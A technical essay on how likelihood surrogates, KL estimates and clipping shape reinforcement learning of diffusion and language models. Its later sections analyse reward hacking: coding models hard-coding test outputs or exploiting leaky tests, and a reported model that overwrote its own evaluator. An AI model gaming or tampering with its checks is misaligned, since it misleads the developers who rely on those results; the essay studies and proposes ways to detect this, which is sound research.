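Without a KL penalty, a biased surrogate may also do little harm because all advantages are zero once a model answers every training question correctly. Exact and approximate updates then both leave the model unchanged. The surrogate can still affect whether training reaches a perfect score and which correct answers remain likely, but it can't make that score unstable. This may help explain why methods with questionable likelihoods score highly on puzzles. A KL penalty removes this protection because the optimum then balances reward against distance from the reference model, and the software has to estimate that distance.

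### Three estimates of the KL penalty

Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of an output under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference model. There are three common estimates of the KL divergence:

$$k_1=\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\delta^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\delta}-1+\delta.$$

GRPO uses $k_3$ for each token. When the software puts one of these estimates directly into the loss, it differentiates the estimate for the sampled outputs but ignores how the parameters affect which outputs the model samples. An estimate with the right average value can therefore have the wrong gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the averages for exact probabilities and fresh samples:

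| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Correct | Zero |
| $k_2$ | Incorrect | Correct |
| $k_3$ | Correct | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped |

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that the gradient of $k_2$ also becomes biased when the samples come from an older model, though usually less than the others.

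Swapping the two models changes the optimum. In the four-answer example, exact training with $k_3$ in the loss would settle at 81 per cent correct answers, compared with 88 per cent under the intended objective. GRPO's usual penalty therefore misses the intended optimum even when every probability is exact.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the choice of estimate on autoregressive models, which have no ELBO gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. Putting $k_1$ in the loss often made training unstable, while putting $k_3$ there kept it stable but pursued a different penalty from the intended one. Subtracting $\beta k_1$ from the reward without differentiating it, which gives the correct gradient, was also stable and produced better models. Qwen trained this way with $\beta=0.05$ scored on average 6 per cent higher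 on mathematics than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19 per cent higher on college science questions outside the training domain.

### When the penalty uses the ELBO

For a diffusion model, the software replaces $\delta$ with a difference between ELBOs, which equals $\delta-\Delta D$. Here $\Delta D$ is how much the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO has changed since the reference model. If the gap hasn't changed, the difference between ELBOs equals $\delta$. Otherwise, the penalty is based on an incorrect distance from the reference model.

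Suppose "hello there" has probability 0.20 in both filling orders under the reference model, and training changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.05. Its true probability more than doubles, from 0.20 to 0.425. The ELBO stays at $\log 0.20$, so $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are all zero and the penalty doesn't counteract the change.

The error can also go the other way. After the misdirected penalty described earlier, the greeting's true probability was 0.215, but its ELBO corresponded to a probability of 0.110. The software would therefore compute $k_2$ as 0.18, when the exact value is about 0.003. It would then push the greeting's ELBO back up, even though the greeting was already more common than under the reference model.

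Ou and colleagues compared the three estimates while training LLaDA-8B on Sudoku with ESPO. With $k_1$, the reward rose somewhat, fluctuated sharply and then collapsed to zero. With $k_3$, it stayed low throughout. Only the $k_2$ run improved steadily, and it reached the highest reward.

Shah and colleagues saw similar instability with exact probabilities, so the ELBO isn't needed to explain the failure of $k_1$. The ELBO probably makes the failure worse, because a $k_1$ penalty computed with it is the extra term from *DiPOD* with the sign reversed, which on average widens the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood.

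The $k_1$ run may also contain indirect evidence that the gap grew in a language model. Ou and colleagues report that the estimated KL divergence fell far below zero. A true KL divergence can't be negative, and over outputs sampled from the current model in random order, the average ELBO difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(y\mid x)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\Delta D(y)].$$

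A negative value would mean that the average gap had grown by more than the KL divergence. The evidence is inconclusive because a practical decoder doesn't fill positions in random order and ESPO reuses each batch for eight updates. The evidence also comes from a run with a faulty penalty, so it doesn't show that the gap grows in ordinary training.

The trouble with $k_3$ comes mostly from its exponential term. Ou and colleagues applied it to whole answers without dividing by length. For a 256-token answer, $k_3$ is about 161 if the ELBO is 0.02 per token lower than the reference model's, but only about 4 if it is higher by the same amount. In both cases $k_2$ is 13. The $k_3$ run had rare but extreme spikes in the estimate and the gradient, which fits this explanation. Shah and colleagues, who computed $k_3$ token by token from exact probabilities, had no such trouble when they put it in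 the loss, but training collapsed partly or completely when they put it in the reward.

The success of $k_2$ also agrees with the autoregressive results, since its gradient for a whole output is $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same as in the method that worked best for Shah and colleagues. But the Sudoku experiment measured reward and smoothness, and its distance estimates came from the same ELBO that the penalty used. A smooth estimate doesn't show that the true distance stayed small, just as flat KL monitors didn't show that vLLM training was failing.

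### Image models and the case for the ELBO

The best evidence against the worry about surrogates comes from image generation. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that reinforcement learning works well there because of the ELBO, and that the choice of loss matters much less.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images by flow matching. The model starts from random noise and moves towards an image in small steps. To train such a network, developers mix an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ to obtain $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction $v=\epsilon-x_0$. Up to a constant, the ELBO is a weighted average of the prediction error:

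$$\log\pi_\theta(x_0)\approx-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v\|^2\big].$$

It needs only the finished image, whatever sampler produced it.

The alternative is to score the recorded path from noise to image. Normally the starting noise determines the image, so the individual steps have no useful probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore adds randomness to every step while preserving the distribution of images at each noise level. Each step then has a Gaussian probability that the software can compute, but it must store the path to do so.

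Choi and colleagues varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler. Their main reward was GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. With the ELBO and deterministic sampling, training reached a score of 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours and was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. With this combination, the four losses they tried gave scores between 0.94 and 0.96, and three repeated runs with each of two losses gave almost the same scores.

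The paper describes the improvement on GenEval as a rise from 0.24, but the untrained model scored 0.24 without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation. With guidance, it scored 0.63. The researchers trained the model without guidance but used guidance when evaluating it on GenEval, so 0.63 is the fairer starting point.

### Accuracy or cheaper sampling?

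These results show that training with the ELBO can achieve a high reward quickly. They don't show that the ELBO is the more accurate likelihood. Choi and colleagues ran one loss, a plain policy gradient without clipping, in several combinations:

| Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Random steps | 0.92 |
| ELBO | Random steps | 0.90 |
| ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 |

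With the same sampler, the path estimate scored slightly higher than the ELBO. Only the ELBO run with random steps needed gradient clipping to stay stable. But with another loss, the ELBO scored 0.96 even with random steps, so this comparison doesn't establish that the path estimate is better.

Most of the speedup came from the sampler. Compared with Flow-GRPO, training with the ELBO was 1.24 times as fast with random sampling, which took 40 steps per image, and 4.68 times as fast with deterministic sampling, which took 10. The path estimate can't use the deterministic sampler, so the faster sampling is an advantage of the ELBO, but a computational one. The two estimates probably also differ in how noisy their gradients are, which can change the speed of training without changing its objective. Choi and colleagues didn't measure this noise separately.

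The comparison of ELBO weightings gives another reason not to equate performance with accuracy. The standard derivation of the likelihood bound leads to $w(t)=(1-t)/t$, but both versions with this weighting trained poorly. Setting $w(t)=1$ worked well, as did a weighting that rescales the error for each image.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Timestep Weighting* that the best weighting also depends on the reward. They fine-tuned a small image model on six rewards. Weightings that emphasised high noise generally worked better for rewards for making images look like cars, while less emphasis on high noise worked better for a reward for matching the edges in reference images. On three rewards, moving the emphasis from high to low noise during training beat every fixed weighting they tried. This suggests that the best surrogate is not always the most accurate likelihood, because the most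 accurate likelihood should be the same for every reward.

A surrogate with the wrong likelihood values can still have the right optimum. In the analysis by Ma and colleagues, changing the weighting shifts training effort between noise levels but leaves the reward-weighted target distribution the same. An ideal network would reach that target with any weighting that covers all noise levels, but a real network with limited capacity and training time may learn a different distribution for each weighting. The image results therefore weaken the inference that a wrong likelihood means a changed objective, at least for errors of this kind.

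### Why a path penalty can also miss the optimum

If the two estimates disagree, the ELBO isn't necessarily the cause, because a KL penalty on paths has its own bias. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty generally doesn't lead to $\pi^*$, even with exact probabilities for every step.

The penalty compares the two models' paths from the same starting noise, and training can't change how often each starting point occurs. Training therefore can't reach $\pi^*$, under which starting points that tend to lead to good images should become more common. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image, so training under an exact path penalty would change nothing.

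Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias with a "memoryless" schedule, which adds so much noise early in generation that the image no longer depends on the starting point. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) shows that, for Gaussian targets, no other schedule recovers the intended distribution. With other schedules, the average moves too little towards high reward, and the outputs remain too spread out. But the memoryless schedule requires infinite noise at the start, which makes it numerically unstable, so developers usually use less noise.

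*Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the noise level of Flow-GRPO, for example, as $a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which is memoryless only when $a=\sqrt2$. Choi and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with $a=0.7$, about half that level. With a KL penalty, the path method, which scores the recorded path, then has the wrong optimum. Without the penalty, the noise level wouldn't matter for the reward gradient, because the method's estimate is unbiased for whatever sampler produced the path.

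The ELBO runs also approximated the KL penalty, using the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions, again with a weight of 1 at every noise level. Choi and colleagues prove that three of their losses share the optimum $\pi^*$, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods and an exact KL divergence.

Most of these runs use $\beta = 0.001$, which makes GenEval almost useless for judging fidelity to the intended objective. If one image's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other should then rise by a factor of about 22,000. The optimal distribution therefore puts nearly all its probability on the best-scoring images. A model can get a high score with any mixture of these images, but fidelity would also require keeping them in the reference model's proportions.

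The model that Choi and colleagues trained on GenEval scored higher than Flow-GRPO on five measures of image quality and prompt agreement that weren't part of its reward, so it hadn't obviously sacrificed quality for the reward. But a model that always drew the same excellent image for each prompt could score equally well. Choi and colleagues didn't measure diversity, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also leave diffusion language models to future work. Those models have an error that image models lack, which comes from their dependence on the order in which tokens are filled in.

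The straight-line test is feasible for language models on a small scale. If the decoder follows a fixed rule, exact replay gives an output's log-probability under both the trained and the reference model. One could sample a few hundred answers to the same question, score them with a reward that has several levels, and plot the rewards against the exact log-ratios. Scatter around the line would show a departure from the optimum, but stopping training early could also cause that departure. Repeating the test on a small model trained with exact likelihoods would show how much of the departure comes from the surrogate.

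## How this differs from reward hacking, and how the two combine

A model can keep producing bad outputs because the reward function scores them too highly, or because the update doesn't reinforce outputs according to their scores. Only the first is reward hacking, but both can produce the same bad outputs, and both can happen in a single training run.

### One coding model, three failures

Suppose a model writes programs and receives a reward of 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 when it fails. Before training, 20 per cent of its programs are correct, 70 per cent contain an ordinary bug, and 10 per cent are hard-coded to return the expected outputs for the test inputs without solving the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists hard-coding among the known ways to exploit coding rewards. A leaky test suite passes the hard-coded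 programs, but a strict suite fails them because it also tests hidden inputs.

With a KL coefficient of 0.5, faithful training multiplies the odds of a passing program against a failing one by $e^2\approx7.4$. When training instead matches rewards to ELBO differences, as in the earlier case, changes in the gap can distort the update. If the gap of the hard-coded programs grows by 2 while all other gaps stay the same, the effect is the same as adding 1 to their reward.

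| Training | Correct | Hard-coded | Ordinary bug | Pass rate in the training log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tests, faithful update | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Leaky tests, faithful update | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Strict tests, distorted update | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Leaky tests, distorted update | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Leaky tests alone and the distorted update alone produce exactly the same model, but the logs differ. With the distorted update and strict tests, the log is disappointing but accurate, while with leaky tests it overstates the share of correct programs by 25 points. When both problems occur together, the log shows the highest share of correct programs, although the model writes slightly fewer of them than before training.

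The errors can also cancel. If the gap of the hard-coded programs had shrunk by 2 instead, training on leaky tests would have produced the model in the first row.

### What the reward curves look like

A developer needs a second measurement to see that a reward is wrong. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four coding models trained for 500 GRPO steps on a reward that included a leaky evaluator's results. A strict evaluator checked the same programs, but its results were not used in training. If hacking spreads, the gap between the two pass rates widens.

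*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and distinguishes several patterns. These include plateaus, where true performance stalls while the training reward keeps rising, and divergences, where true performance falls. At the extreme, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator did so in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems.

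A wrong reward doesn't always lead to hacking. In one comparison in the survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. Random errors are even milder. If a checker randomly accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, the average learning signal shrinks to $1-0.1-0.2=0.7$ of what it would be with an error-free checker. After training with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent with clean rewards.

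When the reward is correct but the update is distorted, the training reward and the true measure follow the same curve, which may rise slowly, level off or collapse, as in the vLLM runs. The outputs may contain ordinary mistakes or harmless habits, such as writing "so" more often, rather than a shared exploit. A developer can't tell from slow learning alone whether the checker makes random errors or the update is weak.

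The combined failure looks like ordinary reward hacking, so a developer would probably blame the tests alone. In the example, making the tests strict would raise the share of correct programs from 19 to 51 per cent, but a quarter of programs would still be hard-coded.

### When only the surrogate falls

Suppose the strict tests fail every hard-coded program, and training lowers their ELBO without making them rarer, as in the penalised two-token step. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the programs score 0.

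The formal definition used by He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, gives the same answer. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the reward used in training, and $J(\pi,R)$ the average true reward of model $\pi$. The training reward is hackable if

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\text{ that maximises }J(\pi,\tilde R).$$

If the training reward is identical to the true reward, a model that maximises it can't score below the reference model on the true reward.

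The distortion from approximate likelihoods resembles reward hacking because in both cases a measure improves while the thing it should measure does not. But the faulty measure here is of probability rather than quality.

"Failed suppression" is a better name than "reward hacking" when the model keeps producing programs that score 0. Adding hidden tests, a remedy for reward hacking, can't help here because these programs already fail the existing tests. The symptom also differs, since the training reward stays low, at least with the decoder that training uses.

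### How a distorted update could help an exploit

Failed suppression can turn into reward hacking if the tests catch an exploit only some of the time. Suppose they catch 60 per cent of hard-coded programs and the mean reward is 0.5. The programs that escape have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5, so the average weight is

$$0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.5=-0.10.$$

Faithful training would make hard-coding rarer. If penalties have only half their proper effect, the average becomes $0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.25=+0.05$, and hard-coding becomes more common. To prevent that, the tests would have to catch two thirds of these programs instead of half. No experiment here tests this. SPG, for example, compared penalties but measured accuracy, not the spread of an exploit.

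A mismeasured KL penalty could have a similar effect. An ELBO-based penalty can fail to detect that an output has become more common, as it did with "hello there", so it may fail to restrain an exploit. Experiments on image models show that hacking gets worse when the penalty is weaker, but not that errors in estimating the penalty weaken it enough to matter.

Updates may also favour outputs that are already probable. With a clipping limit of 20 per cent, a rewarded token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it loses its gradient, whereas a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over whether this explains why certain models improve even when their rewards are random. Some researchers believe it does, while others found the gains inconsistent and attributed them to details of the algorithms and evaluations. In reward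 hacking, clipping would favour an exploit that is common at the start of training, such as opening every answer with "Certainly", over a rare one, such as overwriting the test files.

The mean-field estimate could also favour exploits that are easy to score, because it should work better for a single rewarded word than for parts of a program that have to fit together. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the share of arithmetic problems solved from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. A mean-field update could reinforce such a word at full strength while barely improving real solutions. This too is untested, because the experiment varied the checker's errors and not the likelihood.

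### How it could hold one back

The same weakness would hinder exploits that need several coordinated steps, such as finding a test file, overwriting it and exiting without an error.

Slower optimisation should delay hacking. If a distortion halves every weight, the model needs about twice as many steps to reach the same point. This offers no real protection, because the model also takes twice as long to learn anything useful. A fair comparison is therefore between models with the same training reward, not the same number of steps. In *GRPO-Guard*, a reweighting of the generation steps that sped up training also made image quality decline much earlier. That test changed the weights, and no experiment here slows training by using a noisier likelihood.

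Distortion can also make penalties too strong. With the noise and clipping from the earlier worked example, the average weight on hard-coded programs would be −0.19 instead of −0.10. But the distortion could also lower the weight on honest programs whose estimates are equally noisy.

Some evidence suggests that the update rule changes how much harm wrong rewards do. In autoregressive training without clipping, random reward errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, a short follow-up that restored clipping recovered about 6 points. However, a model can't learn to trigger random errors, so they aren't exploits.

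### Legible text, worse images

Image models provide clearer examples of reward hacking. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. To calculate the reward, they divide the number of character edits needed to correct the text in the image by the length of the requested text, then subtract the result from 1, with a minimum reward of 0. Nothing else in the image affects the reward.

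The table shows results after 600 steps. HPSv3 is a learned model of human preferences, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

| Training | Text legibility | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Same, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
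| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Without a KL penalty, the text became legible but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The penalty prevented most of the damage but slowed learning. Dividing by the standard deviation made the damage slightly worse. Images for the same prompt often get nearly equal rewards, so the division magnifies trivial differences.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10 per cent of images that the legibility reward ranks far higher than two other reward models do. It also resets the reference model from time to time and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. None of this changes the likelihood estimate, so the experiment tests regularisation and advantages.

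Reward hacking doesn't require a likelihood. He et al. also used DiffusionNFT, which adjusts the network's predictions without calculating a likelihood. After 400 steps on GenEval, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 5.66 and diversity fell from 21.84 to 11.78.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward hacking produces unrealistic images full of artefacts across a wide range of rewards. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking partly to giving every generation step the same final reward. Their method optimises that reward only in the middle stage of generation, which changes how the reward is assigned but not how the likelihood is estimated.

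### Drift in centred reward distillation

Centred reward distillation, the image-training method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the ELBO throughout and tries to stop hacking by controlling how far the model drifts. Their concern is a reference model that moves along with training. If every round reaches its optimum and then becomes the new reference, the result after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi^{(K)}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi^{(0)}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(K\,R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

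The KL penalty is then effectively $K$ times weaker than its setting suggests. With $\beta=1$, a reward difference of 0.5 changes the odds between two images by a factor of 1.65 after one round and 148 after ten. If the reward is flawed, the preference that accumulates is flawed too, and this can happen even with exact likelihoods.

They use three countermeasures:

- A separate model generates the training images, so the reference model can follow more slowly.
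- A KL penalty ties the model to the original one, run with classifier-free guidance.
- That penalty is stronger for images with high rewards, where hacking is most likely.

When the reference followed the model quickly, the reward rose faster but the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model generally gave better-looking images. These comparisons vary the reference and the regulariser but keep the ELBO the same.

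A comparison with Advantage Weighted Matching, which also trains from finished images instead of recorded paths, supports the same conclusion. Without guidance, Advantage Weighted Matching reached 0.97 on text legibility, but its score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, fell to −0.64 from the untrained model's 0.87. With guidance, it reached 0.96 on both. Centred reward distillation scored 0.92 on text legibility and 0.87 on ImageReward. Training from finished images can therefore lead to severe reward hacking or to none that these measures detect.

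### Does the likelihood estimate matter?

*GRPO-Guard* comes closest to showing that a distorted update can worsen hacking. It keeps Flow-GRPO's reward but changes the importance ratio, the clipping limits and the weights of the generation steps. Flow-GRPO had never clipped a rewarded image for exceeding the upper limit. After 480 steps of text training, Flow-GRPO scored 0.94 on legibility and the modified version scored 0.93. On the average of three other quality measures, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1, Flow-GRPO scored 0.88 and the modified version scored 0.99.

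The comparison has a confounder, since the modified version also used a third of the learning rate. It doesn't test an inaccurate likelihood either. Let $s$ be the distance between the old and current models' predictions for a step, in units of the step's noise, and let $z$ be standard Gaussian noise. The exact log-ratio is then

$$\log\rho=-\tfrac12s^2-sz.$$

The average of $\log\rho$ is negative even though the average of $\rho$ is exactly 1, as it should be. The correction removes the $-\tfrac12s^2$ term and rescales the rest, so the result is no longer a ratio of probabilities. The correction may improve clipping while making the ratio less accurate. The experiment is therefore evidence that the effective weights influence reward hacking, but not that errors in the likelihood do.

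Choi and colleagues changed the likelihood estimate while keeping the reward, loss and random sampler fixed, and the two runs had similar GenEval scores. On measures outside the reward, the ELBO run had a higher aesthetic score (5.03 against 4.55), but the path run had a higher ImageReward score (0.83 against 0.75). A single pair of runs with mixed results isn't enough to tell whether one estimate leads to more reward hacking than the other.

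Coding models would allow a cleaner experiment, in which leaky and strict tests are each combined with exact and surrogate likelihoods. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on two diffusion and two autoregressive models. Checking programs without running them was a strong alternative to running tests and improved three of the four models. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood, because the two kinds of model differ in much more than how training computes their likelihoods.

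### Repairing the reward with envelope sampling

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study errors in the reward itself. "Surrogate" in their title refers to a cheap judge used in place of expert ratings, rather than to an approximate likelihood. They ask which outputs experts should label so that developers can correct the judge before training on its scores. If the judge's mistakes concern rare outputs, ordinary samples from the untrained model are a poor choice because they will hardly ever include one.

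Envelope sampling is a way to find outputs that training could make common. For each output, it takes the highest probability that training could give it under any reward within a set distance of the judge's. It then samples outputs in proportion to these maxima. In practice, one can train a model on the uncorrected judge, sample outputs from it, and keep the less probable ones more often.

One test of this used clinical notes, where a judge rewarded completeness and so encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Before training, 1.6 per cent of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. After 128 updates, the figure was 19.8 per cent when the labelled notes came from the untrained model and 1.0 per cent when they came from envelope sampling. Another language model, not physicians,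 supplied the reference ratings.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the wrong reward. A model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimally trained model exactly, so there was no training update for an approximate likelihood to distort. The error rate still rose from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. It stayed above 33 per cent with 256 labels from the untrained model's answers, but fell to 2.1 per cent with 256 labels from envelope sampling.

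Using envelope sampling with a diffusion model would bring the likelihood problem back. The method uses an output's exact probability under the trained model to set how often that output is kept. Replacing this probability with an ELBO-based estimate could make the method keep too many outputs whose ELBO is far below their true log-likelihood. Its theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for the judge's reward. Drawing outputs from a model that has actually been trained offers some protection, because the experts then see outputs that the distorted update made common as well as those the judge overrated.

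## How to find out which behaviours training selected

A training log usually contains the reward of every output, so it shows which outputs the checker scored higher. How strongly training reinforced an output also depends on its effective weight, the surrogate's gradient and the other outputs in the batch, none of which a reward log contains.

Suppose a coding model solves a task in two ways. Some of its programs are honest solutions, and others use a shortcut that the tests don't catch. Both kinds pass, and both have an advantage of 0.5. The software reuses each batch several times, and clipping removes 40 per cent of the honest programs' updates but only 5 per cent of the shortcut's. If the remaining updates have ratios near 1, the average weights are

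$$0.60\times0.5=0.30\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.95\times0.5=0.475.$$

If each update changes a program's log-probability by a tenth of its average weight, the probability of the shortcut relative to the honest solution grows by a factor of $e^{1.75}\approx5.8$ over 100 updates. The reward log shows only that both kinds of program passed. In the earlier coding example's terms, the shortcut's gain comes from leaky tests and a distorted update together.

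Clipping could treat the two kinds this differently if the honest programs had noisier ELBO estimates, as tightly connected text probably does.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to record effective weights by type of behaviour. The software already computes advantages, ratios and clipping, so the only extra work is sorting the outputs with a text search or a second model. The record should include, for each type, the number of samples, the average weight and the share that clipping removed. In the example, it would show 0.30 against 0.475. But a weight only multiplies a gradient, so the record can't show whether the gradient changed the true probability.

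Such a record can also expose a problem in the advantage. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same weight as a reasoned answer. In a group with $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. In a group of 16, that is 1 if half the answers are correct and 3.87 if only one is. Suppose a model works out a four-option question 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. It will be right 32.5 per cent of the time, and guesses will account for more than two thirds of its correct answers and of the positive weight.

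The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same weight, whatever the group's composition. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model it averaged 36.6 per cent over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2 for GRPO and 36.3 for the best other method, though it scored three points below GRPO on MATH-500. SignBalance stops the amplification of rare lucky guesses, but it still rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct derivation, and someone has to look at the reasoning to tell them apart.

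The next check is whether probabilities moved in the direction of the advantage. The software rescores a sample of outputs after the update. When VeXact's developers did this, they found that 17.3 per cent of token log-probabilities had moved the wrong way. For a diffusion model, rescoring with the ELBO would test only the surrogate. If the decoder follows a fixed rule, exact replay gives the true change, and it takes much less compute here than in training because it needs no gradients. The check covers only outputs the model has already written, and the probability of a new shortcut in different words may have moved differently.

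Where exact replay isn't possible, a developer can track both an upper and a lower bound for each output. An output has certainly become more probable if its new lower bound is above its old upper bound, and less probable if its new upper bound is below its old lower bound. Otherwise, the bounds don't show which way its probability moved. After the misdirected penalty on "hello there", the ELBO fell, which by itself suggests that the penalty worked. But the exact upper bound rose, so the two bounds together don't show whether the output became less probable. For long texts, the practical EUBO is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, so the two bounds moving apart is only a warning.

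Exact computation removes this uncertainty in a small model, where one can list every output and every filling order. It can show that a mechanism exists, but not that it matters in a large model. *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) shows how much a simplified model can differ from a real one. In its simulator, which describes each problem by a single number, training on random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The same kind of training has changed a real language model's accuracy by more than 20 points.

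A developer can measure reinforcement directly by drawing new samples from the model before and after training and comparing how often a behaviour appears. Both sets of samples must use the same decoding procedure, and ideally the developer repeats the comparison with any other decoder that users will run. Rare behaviours require many samples. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level takes about 2,300 outputs from each model, and detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500. The developer also needs a control to identify the cause of any increase.

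### Training on random rewards

One such control is a second run from the same starting model, with the same prompts and software, in which a coin toss decides each reward. The rewards then contain no information about the outputs. If a behaviour becomes consistently more common over several such runs, the reward did not select it.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, whether or not it was correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such uninformative rewards or got worse.

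Much of the change in Qwen was in style. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28.0 per cent. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this increase would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

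Code also became more common at first when training used correct rewards, but its share then gradually fell. A developer who saw only that run would probably have attributed the early rise to the reward.

### Does clipping explain the gains?

With random rewards, every token is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the updates cancel on average. With clipping, only negative advantages still have an effect when a token's probability ratio is above 1.2, so the average update lowers the token's probability. When the ratio is below 0.8, only positive advantages have an effect, so the average update raises it.

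Both effects pull a token back towards its old probability, but only one of them applies to the most likely tokens. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a token that starts above $1/1.2\approx0.83$ can never reach a ratio of 1.2, and clipping can only push its probability up.

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by turning clipping off and, separately, by taking a single update per batch so that clipping never took effect. Over 650 steps, these runs did not reproduce the rise in accuracy or in the use of code. The results of further runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some runs improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the revised version of February 2026 they give clipping bias as the explanation.

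*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports the opposite result. With Shao and colleagues' settings and the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and by the paper's calculation its contribution to the training objective was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part.

The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the unclipped part points in a new direction at every step, and its accumulated effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A component 17 times smaller that always pointed in the same direction would match it after about $17^2\approx290$ steps. The repeated runs are better evidence, and they conflict with Shao and colleagues' runs.

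*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that, under random rewards, the lower clipping limit spreads the model's probability over more options and the upper limit concentrates it. The net effect of clipping depends on which limit acts more often.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes instead that accurate models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for chance to reward. For $n_c$ correct answers in a group of $G$, random rewards take away, on average,

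$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of the total advantage that correct rewards would have given those answers. The loss is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, the same expression also gives the total that correct rewards would have provided, so on average nothing is left at any level of accuracy. The formula may explain why training fluctuates less in strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

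### Memorised benchmarks and later results

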